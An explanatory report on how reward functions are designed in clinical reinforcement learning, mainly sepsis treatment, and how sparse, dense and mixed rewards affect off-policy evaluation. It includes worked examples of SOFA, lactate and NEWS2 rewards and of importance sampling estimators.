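# Dense and sparse rewards in clinical reinforcement learning, and their effect on off-policy evaluation

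## Treatment as a sequential decision problem, and why its value is estimated from records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for a rule of action that maximizes a numerical measure of success over a whole sequence of decisions, not only at the next step. Much of medicine involves such sequences. A doctor gives a drug, watches the response, adjusts the dose and watches again, and the outcome that matters most may arrive weeks later. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) lists applications to sepsis, mechanical ventilation, sedation, anaesthesia, radiotherapy, epilepsy and blood glucose, most of them developed using past patient records.

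Medicine, unlike games, has no built-in score, as Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup point out in *Reward the Reward Designer*, so researchers must construct a measure of success, called the reward function. Some reward functions give a single reward or penalty at the end of a hospital stay, for survival or death. Others give small rewards or penalties throughout the stay, as blood pressure or organ function improves or worsens. The choice shapes the treatment rule that the program learns. It also affects how well researchers can judge that rule before it is used, because they evaluate it using the same kind of old records that the program learned from.

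### The sepsis task

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. How much fluid and vasopressor a given patient needs, and when, is unsettled. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program called the AI Clinician on this question, using 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Most later sepsis studies have adopted their set-up, so it is a convenient example for defining the terms.

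Each patient's record covers up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis, in 4-hour steps, so a complete record has 18 steps. The *state* describes the patient at a given step. The AI Clinician used 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to sort patients' measurements into 750 clusters of similar condition. The *action* is the treatment during the step, which combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), for example, sets the fluid levels for a 4-hour step at none, less than 500 mL, 500 to 1,000 mL, 1,000 to 2,000 mL, and 2,000 mL or more. The *reward* is a number assigned to each step. In the AI Clinician it is zero at every step except the last, where it is +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100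 if the patient dies. An *episode* is one patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹⁷r₁₇

*ABC's of AI*, a guide to AI studies for clinicians, explains that a discount factor (γ) near 1 gives distant outcomes such as death nearly full weight, while one near 0 favours immediate physiological improvement. The AI Clinician uses γ = 0.99, so a patient who survives a full 18-step episode has a return of 0.99¹⁷ × 100, or 84.3.

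A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each of the 25 actions. Its *value* is the average return expected if patients were treated according to it. With rewards of ±100 and no discounting, value depends only on mortality. If a fraction m of patients die, the value is 100 × (1 − 2m), or 58 at a mortality of 21%. Discounting makes the value depend on length of stay as well. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used a cohort with 21% mortality and episodes averaging 13 steps. Their discount factor of 0.95 lowers the value of the doctors' own treatment to about 30, although the same number of patients die.

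Some of these routine choices can change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. The 4-hour step is mostly a convention. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten use only a 4-hour step, two use a 1-hour step and one uses both. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce policies that perform poorly with any other timing. Standard evaluation on records with the same fixed schedule does not detect this weakness.

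### Learning without trying

A program learning a game can try a move and see what happens. In intensive care, this kind of experiment would mean giving a patient a dose that no doctor has judged right. Clinical researchers therefore work *offline*, which means the program learns only from a fixed set of past episodes. The *behaviour policy* is the treatment pattern that produced those episodes, in practice the combined habits of many clinicians. The *target policy* is the policy being evaluated. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) uses the term *off-policy* for methods that can learn the value of one policy while another is making the decisions.

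Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were no data on very sick patients without treatment, and the algorithm gave this untried option a higher value than treatments with known poor results. In another experiment, the program could decide only when to intubate. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors, but the excess disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the available actions. Because such errors could harm patients, Zhao treats a good result on records as an early step, to be followed by stress tests, silent trials (the system runs, but its advice does not reach the patient) and controlled studies.

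### What off-policy evaluation estimates, and when it can

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the target policy's value from episodes recorded under the behaviour policy. This value is the counterfactual average return that patients would have had if the target policy had chosen their doses. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician on a second database, with 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, and estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the learned policy. A survivor of a full 18-step episode has a return of only 84.3, so an average of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died, unless the patients with the most weight in the estimate had shorter episodes.

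Some OPE methods give more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles the target policy. Others fit a model of the policy's value, and some combine the two. All three approaches require a common set of conditions.

One requirement is overlap, which means that clinicians must sometimes have chosen any action the target policy might choose, for patients with the same history. In symbols, b(a | h) > 0 whenever π(a | h) > 0, where b is the behaviour policy, π is the target policy and h is the recorded history. Any positive probability is enough in principle, but 25 actions over 18 steps allow about 10²⁵ different courses of treatment, so hardly any patient will have followed a particular one. Of the 3,855 test patients in the study by Gottesman and colleagues, on average only 25 had received exactly the doses that the learned policy recommended at every step. Their stays were also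 unusually short, at 3.7 steps against the usual 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

The records must also include every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, a condition called no unmeasured confounding. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, state it as sequential ignorability, which means that, given the recorded history, the action taken is independent of the outcomes that would follow from each possible course of treatment. They think that observational data almost always violate this condition when the behaviour policy is unknown. Little of what doctors learn by looking at patients and talking to them reaches the database. For example, an undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition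 of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also complicating the illness. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists control of the infection's source, antimicrobial decisions and clinical judgement as other factors that records may miss.

Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias from even small gaps of this kind can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. As a rough illustration, if a hidden factor inflates the ratio of action probabilities by 10% at each of 18 steps, the product of the ratios is 5.6 times too large. No statistical test on the records can establish that they include every confounder, so the argument for this has to come from clinical knowledge. The recorded action must also be the treatment the patient received, and Zhao warns that an entry may show only that a treatment was ordered.

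Methods that reweight patients need the behaviour policy's probabilities. Hospital records contain the dose that a doctor gave but not the probability that the doctor would have given another, so researchers have to estimate the policy. Sun and Tang do so with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up what doctors did for the patients in the most similar states. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that the errors of such estimates tend to be larger where the probabilities are small. Errors there distort the weights most, because the weights are calculated by dividing by these probabilities.

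The study checks whether an evaluation rates random dosing below the doctors' treatment, as any evaluation should. Under a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside score of acute deterioration, one widely used estimator gave a policy of random doses a value of −3.84, while the doctors' recorded return was −4.39. This makes random dosing look better than the doctors' treatment, so the sensible conclusion is that the estimate is wrong.

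### Sparse, dense and mixed rewards

The AI Clinician's reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero at nearly every step, with a single reward at the end. A *dense* reward is non-zero at many steps and usually follows physiology, clinical events or the burden of treatment. A *mixed* reward combines a terminal reward with intermediate ones. Glucose control in diabetes suits a dense reward because each step can be rewarded for a reading in range. In sepsis the outcome appears only at the end, and Gottesman and colleagues name this, together with poor overlap, as a main reason why OPE is unreliable there. Without an intermediate signal, an evaluator can often judge only a whole course of treatment rather than the individual decisions in it.

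Density describes how many steps carry a reward, regardless of its size. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) observe in *medR* that in mixed clinical rewards the terminal component is often so large that it overshadows the rest. One sepsis reward in the experiments of Luo and colleagues gives +15 for survival and −15 for death. A one-point worsening on SOFA, a score of organ failure, subtracts 0.125, and a change in blood lactate moves the reward by at most 2. This reward is dense, but the terminal component is likely to dominate most returns. The learned value model's errors are consistent with this. They clustered at high estimated values under this reward, as they did under a purely terminal reward of ±100, and Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had failed to capture the terminal component. The pattern was absent under the NEWS2 reward, where death subtracts only 1 at the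 last step.

### Two meanings of reliability

Suppose a policy earns one point for every step at which a patient's blood pressure is in a target range. With ample data, an OPE method might estimate the policy's value under this reward almost perfectly, but the estimate would not show whether patients live longer, because a short-term goal such as a particular blood pressure may be only loosely related to survival. An estimate can therefore be reliable in two senses. It can be close to the value that the reward defines, which is a statistical and causal matter, and that value can reflect what matters to patients, which is a clinical one. A reward for survival reflects what matters to patients, but the estimate of its value may be too noisy to use.

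In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated a learned policy for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, on 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. Under a reward based mainly on disability after three months, the estimated gain over the doctors was +0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration raised the gain to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee removed the part of the reward that patients' initial condition predicted, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Much of the apparent benefit therefore seems to have reflected how ill the patients were to begin with. The p-value of 0.0002 measured only how steady the estimate was across 15 rounds of cross-validation. The correction is a stress test, not a measurement of the drugs' true effect, so it undermines the claim of benefit without proving that there is none.

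Reward density also affects learning and evaluation differently. During learning, intermediate rewards can help an algorithm with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of the 18 decisions contributed to the outcome. During evaluation, the policy is already fixed, so density affects only the estimate of its value. Researchers need not use the same reward for both. Xu and colleagues build on an older distinction between the reward that drives learning and the "fitness" by which an outside observer judges the result. Sun and Tang make a small distinction of this kind by discounting at 0.99 during learning and not at all during evaluation. Because their reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, the value they estimate is the percentage of patients who survive.

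When a study changes the reward and the estimated value goes up, the policy may have improved, the estimate may have become more accurate, or the number may now measure something else. Rhee's +0.0069 and +0.0101 are values under two different rewards, so their sizes alone do not show which policy is better for patients. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, with a reward they learned from discharge summaries. They trained every policy with the same algorithm and settings, so that only the reward differed, and compared the policies on clinical outcomes such as mortality, days free of organ support and the speed of recovery from shock.

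## How clinical reward functions are built

Most clinical reward functions add up a few parts. One part scores how the patient's stay ended. Others follow the patient's physiology, mark events such as remission, or charge for treatment. In general form, the reward at one step is

r = w₁ · outcome + w₂ · physiology + w₃ · events − w₄ · treatment

where the outcome term is zero until the last step. A sparse reward keeps only that term. The weights w₁ to w₄ set exchange rates, for example how large an improvement in a blood test makes up for one more dose of a drug. The designer also has to decide how long after treatment a death still counts, what to do about measurements that nobody took, and whether to score the patient's condition or the change in it since the previous step.

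### The terminal outcome

The AI Clinician uses a terminal reward of ±100, but ±1 would rank policies the same way, because multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. The size matters only when the designer adds another reward component. The zero point matters even without one, because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, a death at the first step gives a return of −100 and a death at the eighteenth gives −84.3, so the reward favours later deaths over earlier ones. If death scores 0 and survival 100, the timing of a death doesn't affect the return.

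Designers disagree about which deaths to count. Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days. Luo and colleagues switched to deaths in hospital, on clinical advice, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. Xu and colleagues count only deaths before discharge from intensive care, because they think an algorithm should be judged only on outcomes it can control. They argue that if it loses reward for a death 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a poor choice. The drawback of the short window is that the algorithm earns the full reward for survival even when a patient leaves intensive care alive and dies on the ward the next day.

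The choice between hospital mortality and 28-day mortality changes the terminal reward for a fair number of patients. In *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recommend temperature and blood pressure targets, with a terminal reward of +50 if the patient was alive at 28 days and −50 if not. Of their 2,198 training patients, 284 died in hospital and 362 died within 28 days. At least 78 patients would therefore move from −50 to +50 if the reward counted hospital deaths instead.

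### Changes in a score

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added physiology to the fluid and vasopressor task. They used the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24, and blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. Their reward for an intermediate step, which Luo and colleagues later reused, is

r = C₀ · 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] + C₁ · (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

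with C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. A prime marks the value at the next step, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The terminal reward is +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if not, although elsewhere the paper names death in hospital as its outcome.

Consider a patient whose SOFA score reads 8, 8, 10 and 6 at four successive times and whose lactate reads 4, 4, 5 and 3 mmol/L. The four readings make three steps:

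- In the first step nothing changes, and the patient loses 0.025 because the organ failure has persisted.
- In the second, SOFA rises by 2, which costs 0.25, and lactate rises by 1, which costs 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. The reward is −1.77.
- In the third, SOFA falls by 4, which earns 0.50, and lactate falls by 2, which earns 2 × tanh(2) = 1.93. The reward is +2.43.

The patient then leaves intensive care alive, which earns a reward of 15. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler formula, −0.3 times the change in SOFA. The table gives the same patient's undiscounted rewards under both formulas and under a terminal reward alone.

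| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only (±100) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 | 100 |
| SOFA and lactate (Raghu and colleagues) | −0.03 | −1.77 | +2.43 | +15 | 15.63 |
| SOFA change (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 | −0.60 | +1.20 | +50 | 50.60 |

The terminal reward does not show that the second step went badly. The SOFA and lactate reward reflects the setback immediately, but does not show whether the treatment caused it. Likewise, the +2.43 is assigned to the step in which the readings improved, even if the patient was responding to an antibiotic given the day before.

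The intermediate rewards make little difference to this patient's total. Another survivor whose readings stayed at 8 and 4 would earn 14.93, only 0.70 less. If this patient had died, the total would have been 30 lower. Raghu and colleagues kept the intermediate rewards small so that they would not eclipse the terminal one, and used tanh to limit the effect of the largest jumps in lactate, which were far bigger than the average change. However, tanh limits the reward for each step, not the sum over the whole stay. A lactate level that climbs by 1 mmol/L in each of ten steps lowers the total by 15.2, slightly more than the reward for survival.

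The constants also set the relative weight of the two measurements. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate is penalized as much as a rise of 12 points in SOFA, which is half the scale. Keeping the intermediate rewards small does not explain why lactate should count for so much more. The paper also describes the reward as penalizing high SOFA scores, but the C₀ penalty for an unchanged score is 0.025 whether the score is 2 or 20.

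Rewards for change can depend on the intermediate values as well as the first and last. For SOFA, rises and falls cancel, so under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, any patient who goes from 8 to 6 earns 0.6 before discounting, whatever happened in between. For lactate they do not cancel, because tanh compresses large changes more than small ones. The example patient's lactate rose by 1 and then fell by 2, earning 0.41 in all, whereas a patient who went directly from 4 to 3 would earn 1.52.

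Later authors have sometimes changed the formula. Tan and colleagues, who cite the same line of work, replace the flat penalty with c₀ · tanh(number of failing organs), which applies at every step, not only when the score stays the same. Two studies that report a SOFA and lactate reward may therefore be estimating different quantities.

### Levels of a score

A reward can also score the patient's condition directly. NEWS2 adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Luo and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the rescaled score at every step and a further 1 at the last step if the patient dies. If the example patient's rescaled scores were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the rewards would be −0.4, −0.5 and −0.3, for a total of −1.2. In the third step, the SOFA and lactate reward is strongly positive because the patient is getting better, while the NEWS2 reward is negative because the patient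 is still ill.

The common scale sets a weight between components, although Luo and colleagues say it removes the need to tune one. Death carries the same penalty as one 4-hour step at the worst possible score. The reward also penalizes the level of the score at every step, so penalties accumulate over time. A survivor with a score of 0.3 in all 18 steps has an undiscounted return of −5.4, which is lower than the −2.8 of a patient who dies after three steps at 0.6.

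Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, based the reward on the predicted risk of death instead of a bedside score. On their clinical colleagues' recommendation, they penalised each step by the log odds of death in hospital, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. They fitted the prediction model on a part of the sepsis data set aside for the purpose. This reward turns a rare final event into a signal at every step, which suited their program because it planned only 20 hours ahead.

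When the penalty is the patient's log odds of death, a given change in risk counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1% reduces the penalty by 0.70, while lowering it from 50% to 49% reduces it by 0.04. Both changes prevent one death in a hundred, but the first changes the penalty about 17 times as much. Log odds are also negative whenever the risk is below 50%, so each additional step below that level improves the total, whereas with NEWS2 each additional step at which the patient has any abnormal sign worsens it. The sum of the log odds is the logarithm of the product of the odds at each step, and it counts the same possible death many times. Parbhoo and colleagues describe it as measuring the patient's odds of death over the period, which is not strictly correct.

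The same paper gives a reward for HIV treatment, in which a step lasts about six months:

r = −0.7 log V + 0.6 log C − 0.2 M  if the virus is detectable

r = 5 + 0.6 log C − 0.2 M  if it is not

Here V is the viral load, C is the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks) and M is the number of viral mutations, which can lead to drug resistance. Parbhoo and colleagues weight viral load most heavily because it often gives the earliest warning that treatment is failing. They add the 5 points to encourage lasting suppression.

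This bonus is large. With logarithms to base 10 and a detection limit of 50 copies per millilitre, a fall from 1,000,000 copies to 50 raises the reward by 3.0, and crossing the limit raises it by another 6.2. The limit depends on the laboratory test, so a patient with 100 copies would receive the bonus under a test that detects only 400 or more, but not under one that can detect 100.

### Events, recovery and the cost of treatment

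Some rewards respond to particular events. *EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, introduces a simulated benchmark for treatments that doctors adjust over a short course of visits. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's reward as a bonus for remission, an equal penalty for an adverse event, a deduction for each treatment and a term for the burden of symptoms. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the values as +64 for remission, −64 for an adverse event and a deduction of 1 to 4 for each treatment. The reward is dense by this report's definition, because treatment subtracts from it at every visit, but the two rare events account for most of what a policy can gain or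 lose.

Equal and opposite values for remission and an adverse event treat the harm of one as equal to the benefit of the other. Leaving symptoms aside, if a treatment brings remission in 30% of patients and an adverse event in 30%, the two cancel out and only the negative reward for its cost remains. A treatment that costs 4 is worth choosing over one that costs 1 only if it raises the remission rate minus the adverse event rate by at least 3/64, or 4.7 percentage points. A designer who thinks a serious side effect is worse than a remission is good would need a penalty larger than 64. Rhee's penalty for early neurological deterioration after a stroke also requires a judgment about how to weigh harm against benefit, but in that case the harm appears in hospital records only if staff notice it and write it down.

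For patients on a ventilator, recovery may mean breathing unaided. A common measure is ventilator-free days, the number of days in a fixed period on which the patient is alive and off the machine. Xu and colleagues considered a published reward of this kind for their 2,168 ventilated patients, but found that it gave too few non-zero values to train a policy efficiently, so they adopted another intermediate reward. They conclude that a reward designed for one group of patients may not work for another, even within the same database.

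In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude propose three recovery bonuses for chronic disease, given for a first meaningful improvement, an intermediate milestone and sustained control. For high blood pressure, the first bonus requires a fall of at least 15 mmHg in systolic pressure, and control means a reading below 130/80. Each action also has a cost for the clinician, the patient and the clinic.

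The paper estimates that a typical group of patients would earn 0.7 to 1.5 milestone bonuses per patient per year. A reward for full control alone would occur about 0.2 times per patient per year, and a reward based on death about 0.01 times. Adding smaller events, such as losing control again, would raise the number to between 5 and 30 for patients who measure their blood pressure at home. Each milestone earns its bonus only once, so apart from action costs, the undiscounted return is the same whether control takes two months or eleven. The preference for speed in the paper's title must therefore come from the discount factor or from an extra penalty for stalled progress.

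A penalty for treatment can also compensate for a flaw in a simulator. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) discusses GYMIC, a sepsis simulator learned from intensive care records. GYMIC reuses the SOFA and lactate reward, and its developers proposed adding a penalty for high doses. Some treatments in the data were so rare that every patient who received them happened to do well, so they became guaranteed cures in the simulator. Liventsev and colleagues accept that the penalty was necessary but call it a form of confirmation bias, because it builds the developers' belief in low doses into the test that is supposed to compare doses.

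The HeartPole and Auto-ALS simulators show two simple reward patterns. In HeartPole, where a worker uses coffee, beer and sleep to manage productivity, the agent receives small rewards for productive work and a very large penalty for a heart attack. In Auto-ALS, which simulates emergency care, the agent receives 1 for success and -1 for failure, with further penalties for blunders and for each time step to discourage unnecessary actions.

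### Rewards written by language models

Xu and colleagues hand much of the design to a language model. Their method, medR, gives the model a statistical summary of each variable, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model selects the variables that matter most for the disease, repeated runs vote on the selection, and clinicians check the result. The model then writes the reward function as computer code, in the form

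R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) · Σ ω · S(v) · U(Δt)

The potential Φ is a score for the patient's health, and the reward follows its change from one step to the next. The sum runs over the selected variables. For each one, ω is a weight, S(v) scores the measured value from 0 to 1, and U(Δt) reduces that score as the measurement gets older. The factor δ(t) shrinks the whole potential over time to discourage long stays, and C(a) is a penalty for the dose. The change in Φ has the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged when added to an existing reward. medR has no separate reward for survival, so the shaping term and the dose penalty are the whole objective.

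The sample function for sepsis scores six variables. Mean blood pressure scores highest at 75 mmHg and heart rate at 85 beats per minute. SOFA is scored as exp(−0.1 × SOFA), which gives 0.45 for a SOFA of 8. Lactate gets the full score up to 1.6 mmol/L, and its score halves with every further 1.4 mmol/L. For the example patient, the average of the SOFA and lactate scores starts at 0.38, then stays at 0.38, falls to 0.28 and rises to 0.53 over the three steps. Physiology has a third of the weight in the potential, so the three rewards would be 0, −0.03 and +0.08, ignoring the other terms and discounting. The second and third rewards have the same signs as in the SOFA and lactate reward of Raghu and colleagues.

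The dose penalty weighs much more over a whole stay than it appears to in a single step. In the sample function, a middle dose of both fluid and vasopressor subtracts 0.25 from the reward at each one-hour step. The largest possible improvement in physiology, from the worst readings to the best, adds about 0.33. Changes in the potential largely cancel over a stay, while the penalties add up, so two hours at these doses outweigh that improvement. The language model was instructed to let no component overpower the others, but the components may be balanced within a single step and still be far out of balance over three days.

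The method generates several candidate reward functions and compares them on data from past patients, using three correlations. A good candidate gives higher total rewards to patients with better outcomes, to patients with more recent measurements, and to patients who improved on low doses. An algorithm then selects the candidate that best balances these three criteria. The outcome score is 1 for survival plus the fraction of steps at which SOFA stayed close to its value on admission. As written, the formula treats a large improvement in SOFA the same way as a large deterioration, although its stated purpose is to detect increases.

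For comparison, Xu and colleagues also had a language model assign rewards directly. The model is given a patient's whole record, including the outcome, and divides +15 or −15 among the steps it rates as decisive. All other steps receive 0. For the example patient, it might put 5 on the second step and 10 on the third. The undiscounted total always equals that of a terminal reward, so only the timing changes. Because the model's input includes the outcome, it may reward a decision that preceded a recovery but did not contribute to it.

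### Rewards learned from notes and from clinicians' behaviour

Tan and colleagues learn their reward from discharge summaries. A language model first reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5. A death scores 1 if it followed a rapid and possibly preventable decline, and 2 if it followed a long, largely irreversible illness. Survivors score 3, 4 or 5 for poor, partial or good recovery. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries, and they agreed with the model almost as closely as they agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

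These scores describe whole stays, and the reward has to apply to single steps. Tan and colleagues therefore train a neural network that takes the patient's state and treatment and produces a reward, and they add up its rewards over each stay to get a total R. For two patients i and j, the model's probability that i had the better course is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

A difference of 2 between the totals corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network until patients with higher scores tend to have higher totals. Pairs get more weight when their scores are further apart and when both summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment.

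The resulting reward is dense, but the comparisons behind it concern only totals, so no doctor or language model has judged any individual dose. How the network divides a total among the steps depends on its structure and on patterns that many patients share. The summaries cover the whole hospital stay, while the reward applies to a window of at most 72 hours, so a complication in the second week can lower the rewards for treatment on the first day.

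After training, Tan and colleagues cut off extreme rewards and pass the rest through tanh, so that each lies between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of individual steps by reward but can change how patients rank by total reward. With a scaling constant of 1, a patient with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with rewards of 1.4 and 1.4 before the transformation (3 against 2.8), but a lower total after it (1.00 against 1.77). In their test data, the average reward per patient still rose with the summary score (rank correlation 0.63).

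Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from clinicians' decisions by looking for one under which the recorded treatment would be close to optimal. Tan and colleagues object that clinicians differ in expertise and follow local protocols, so their decisions are often not close to optimal. Behaviour alone also cannot determine the reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every treatment equally good. If the method assumes that clinicians are nearly optimal, the resulting reward is poorly suited to testing whether another policy would do better.

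### Missing measurements

A reward based on physiology needs a value at every four-hour step, but nurses and doctors do not take every measurement that often. The usual solution is to carry the last value forward. Tan and colleagues do this and also record how long ago each measurement was taken. Zhang and colleagues carry values forward and fill the remaining gaps with values from similar patients.

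Carrying values forward changes when a reward arrives and sometimes how large it is. If nobody had measured the example patient's lactate at its peak of 5, the record would read 4, 4, 4 and 3. The lactate part of the reward would then be 0 in the second step and +1.52 in the third. The total would be 1.52, compared with 0.41 when the peak is recorded, so the missing blood test would add 1.11 to the return even though the patient's illness is the same. Doctors usually test more often when they are worried, so these gaps are unlikely to be random.

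medR gives older measurements less weight. In the sepsis example, the factor is U = exp(−Δt / 6), with Δt in hours, so a 12-hour-old value keeps 14% of its weight. This avoids treating an old normal heart rate as proof that the patient is stable now. But because the reward depends on changes in the potential Φ, a healthy patient loses reward as their measurements age and regains it when they are next measured. The sample sepsis code also makes the freshness of the data a separate component of the potential, with the same weight as physiology, so a new set of blood tests can increase the reward as much as a recovery does.

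### Where the weights come from

Xu and colleagues describe the choice of parameters and weights in existing clinical rewards as largely ad hoc, and the published explanations mostly support this description. Raghu and colleagues report that they tried several sets of values, and they explain the overall size of their constants but not the ratio between them. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for their values of −0.3 and ±50. Researchers often reuse values from earlier work. Xu and colleagues found no earlier terminal reward for dialysis, so they adopted the ±100 that others had used for sepsis and ventilation. They then combined it with an existing reward based on kidney function to make a mixed reward.

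Clinicians' advice helps more with choosing what a reward should measure than with setting its numerical values. Clinicians working with Parbhoo and colleagues recommended the log odds of death, but Parbhoo and colleagues note that little clinical literature addresses what sepsis treatment should optimize. For HIV, they could build on an earlier reward because doctors already judge treatment by viral load and CD4 count. Parbhoo and colleagues also repeated their analysis with different weights for these two measurements, a simple way to check whether a conclusion depends on the weights.

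Singh and colleagues base their reward weights on ACCESS, a US Medicare payment scheme that rewards clinics when enough patients reach either a minimum improvement or full control, and treats the two as roughly equally important. They therefore give the first and last milestones about the same weight, and argue that this makes their reward less arbitrary than one chosen by analysts. However, the scheme has no equivalent of their intermediate milestone and does not set the penalty for each action. It also reflects what an insurer has agreed to pay for, whereas a patient might well value full control more than twice as much as a first improvement.

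## Importance sampling and the timing of rewards

Importance sampling is the family of OPE methods that reweights recorded patients. A patient counts for more if the target policy was more likely than the doctors to choose the treatment the patient received, and less if it was less likely. The method needs no model of the disease. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, point out that it also works with an incomplete description of the patient's state, although it still assumes no unmeasured confounding. Its weakness is high variance, which depends partly on when the rewards arrive.

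### Four estimators

At each step, the action ratio is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's:

ρᵢₜ = π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Multiplying the ratios for patient i from the first step up to step t gives the weight wᵢₜ. The weight for the whole episode is Wᵢ, the return is Gᵢ, and there are n patients. *Ordinary importance sampling* (IS) multiplies each patient's return by the weight for the whole episode and averages the results:

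IS = (1/n) · Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ

*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

WIS = Σᵢ Wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ

*Per-decision importance sampling* (PDIS), which later authors credit to Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, weights each reward separately and uses only the ratios up to that step:

PDIS = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ

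Leaving out the later ratios does not bias the estimate. Tomorrow's dose cannot change today's blood pressure, and the later ratios average 1 whatever has happened so far, so they add only noise to today's reward. *Weighted PDIS* combines the two ideas by dividing by the sum of the weights at each step:

weighted PDIS = Σₜ γᵗ · (Σᵢ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢₜ)

Suppose there are two treatments, and the target policy gives the recommended one with probability 0.9, while doctors chose each treatment half of the time. The importance ratio at each step is then 1.8 for the recommended treatment and 0.2 for the other. Each step earns a reward of 1 if the patient's blood pressure is in range, and rewards are not discounted.

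| Patient | Treatments | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | recommended, recommended | 1.8 | 3.24 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| B | recommended, other | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | other, recommended | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The four estimates are:

- IS: (3.24 × 2 + 0.36 × 1 + 0.36 × 1) / 3 = 2.40
- WIS: 7.20 / 3.96 = 1.82
- PDIS: 2.0 / 3 for the first step plus 3.6 / 3 for the second, or 1.87
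- Weighted PDIS: 2.0 / 3.8 for the first step plus 3.6 / 3.96 for the second, or 1.44

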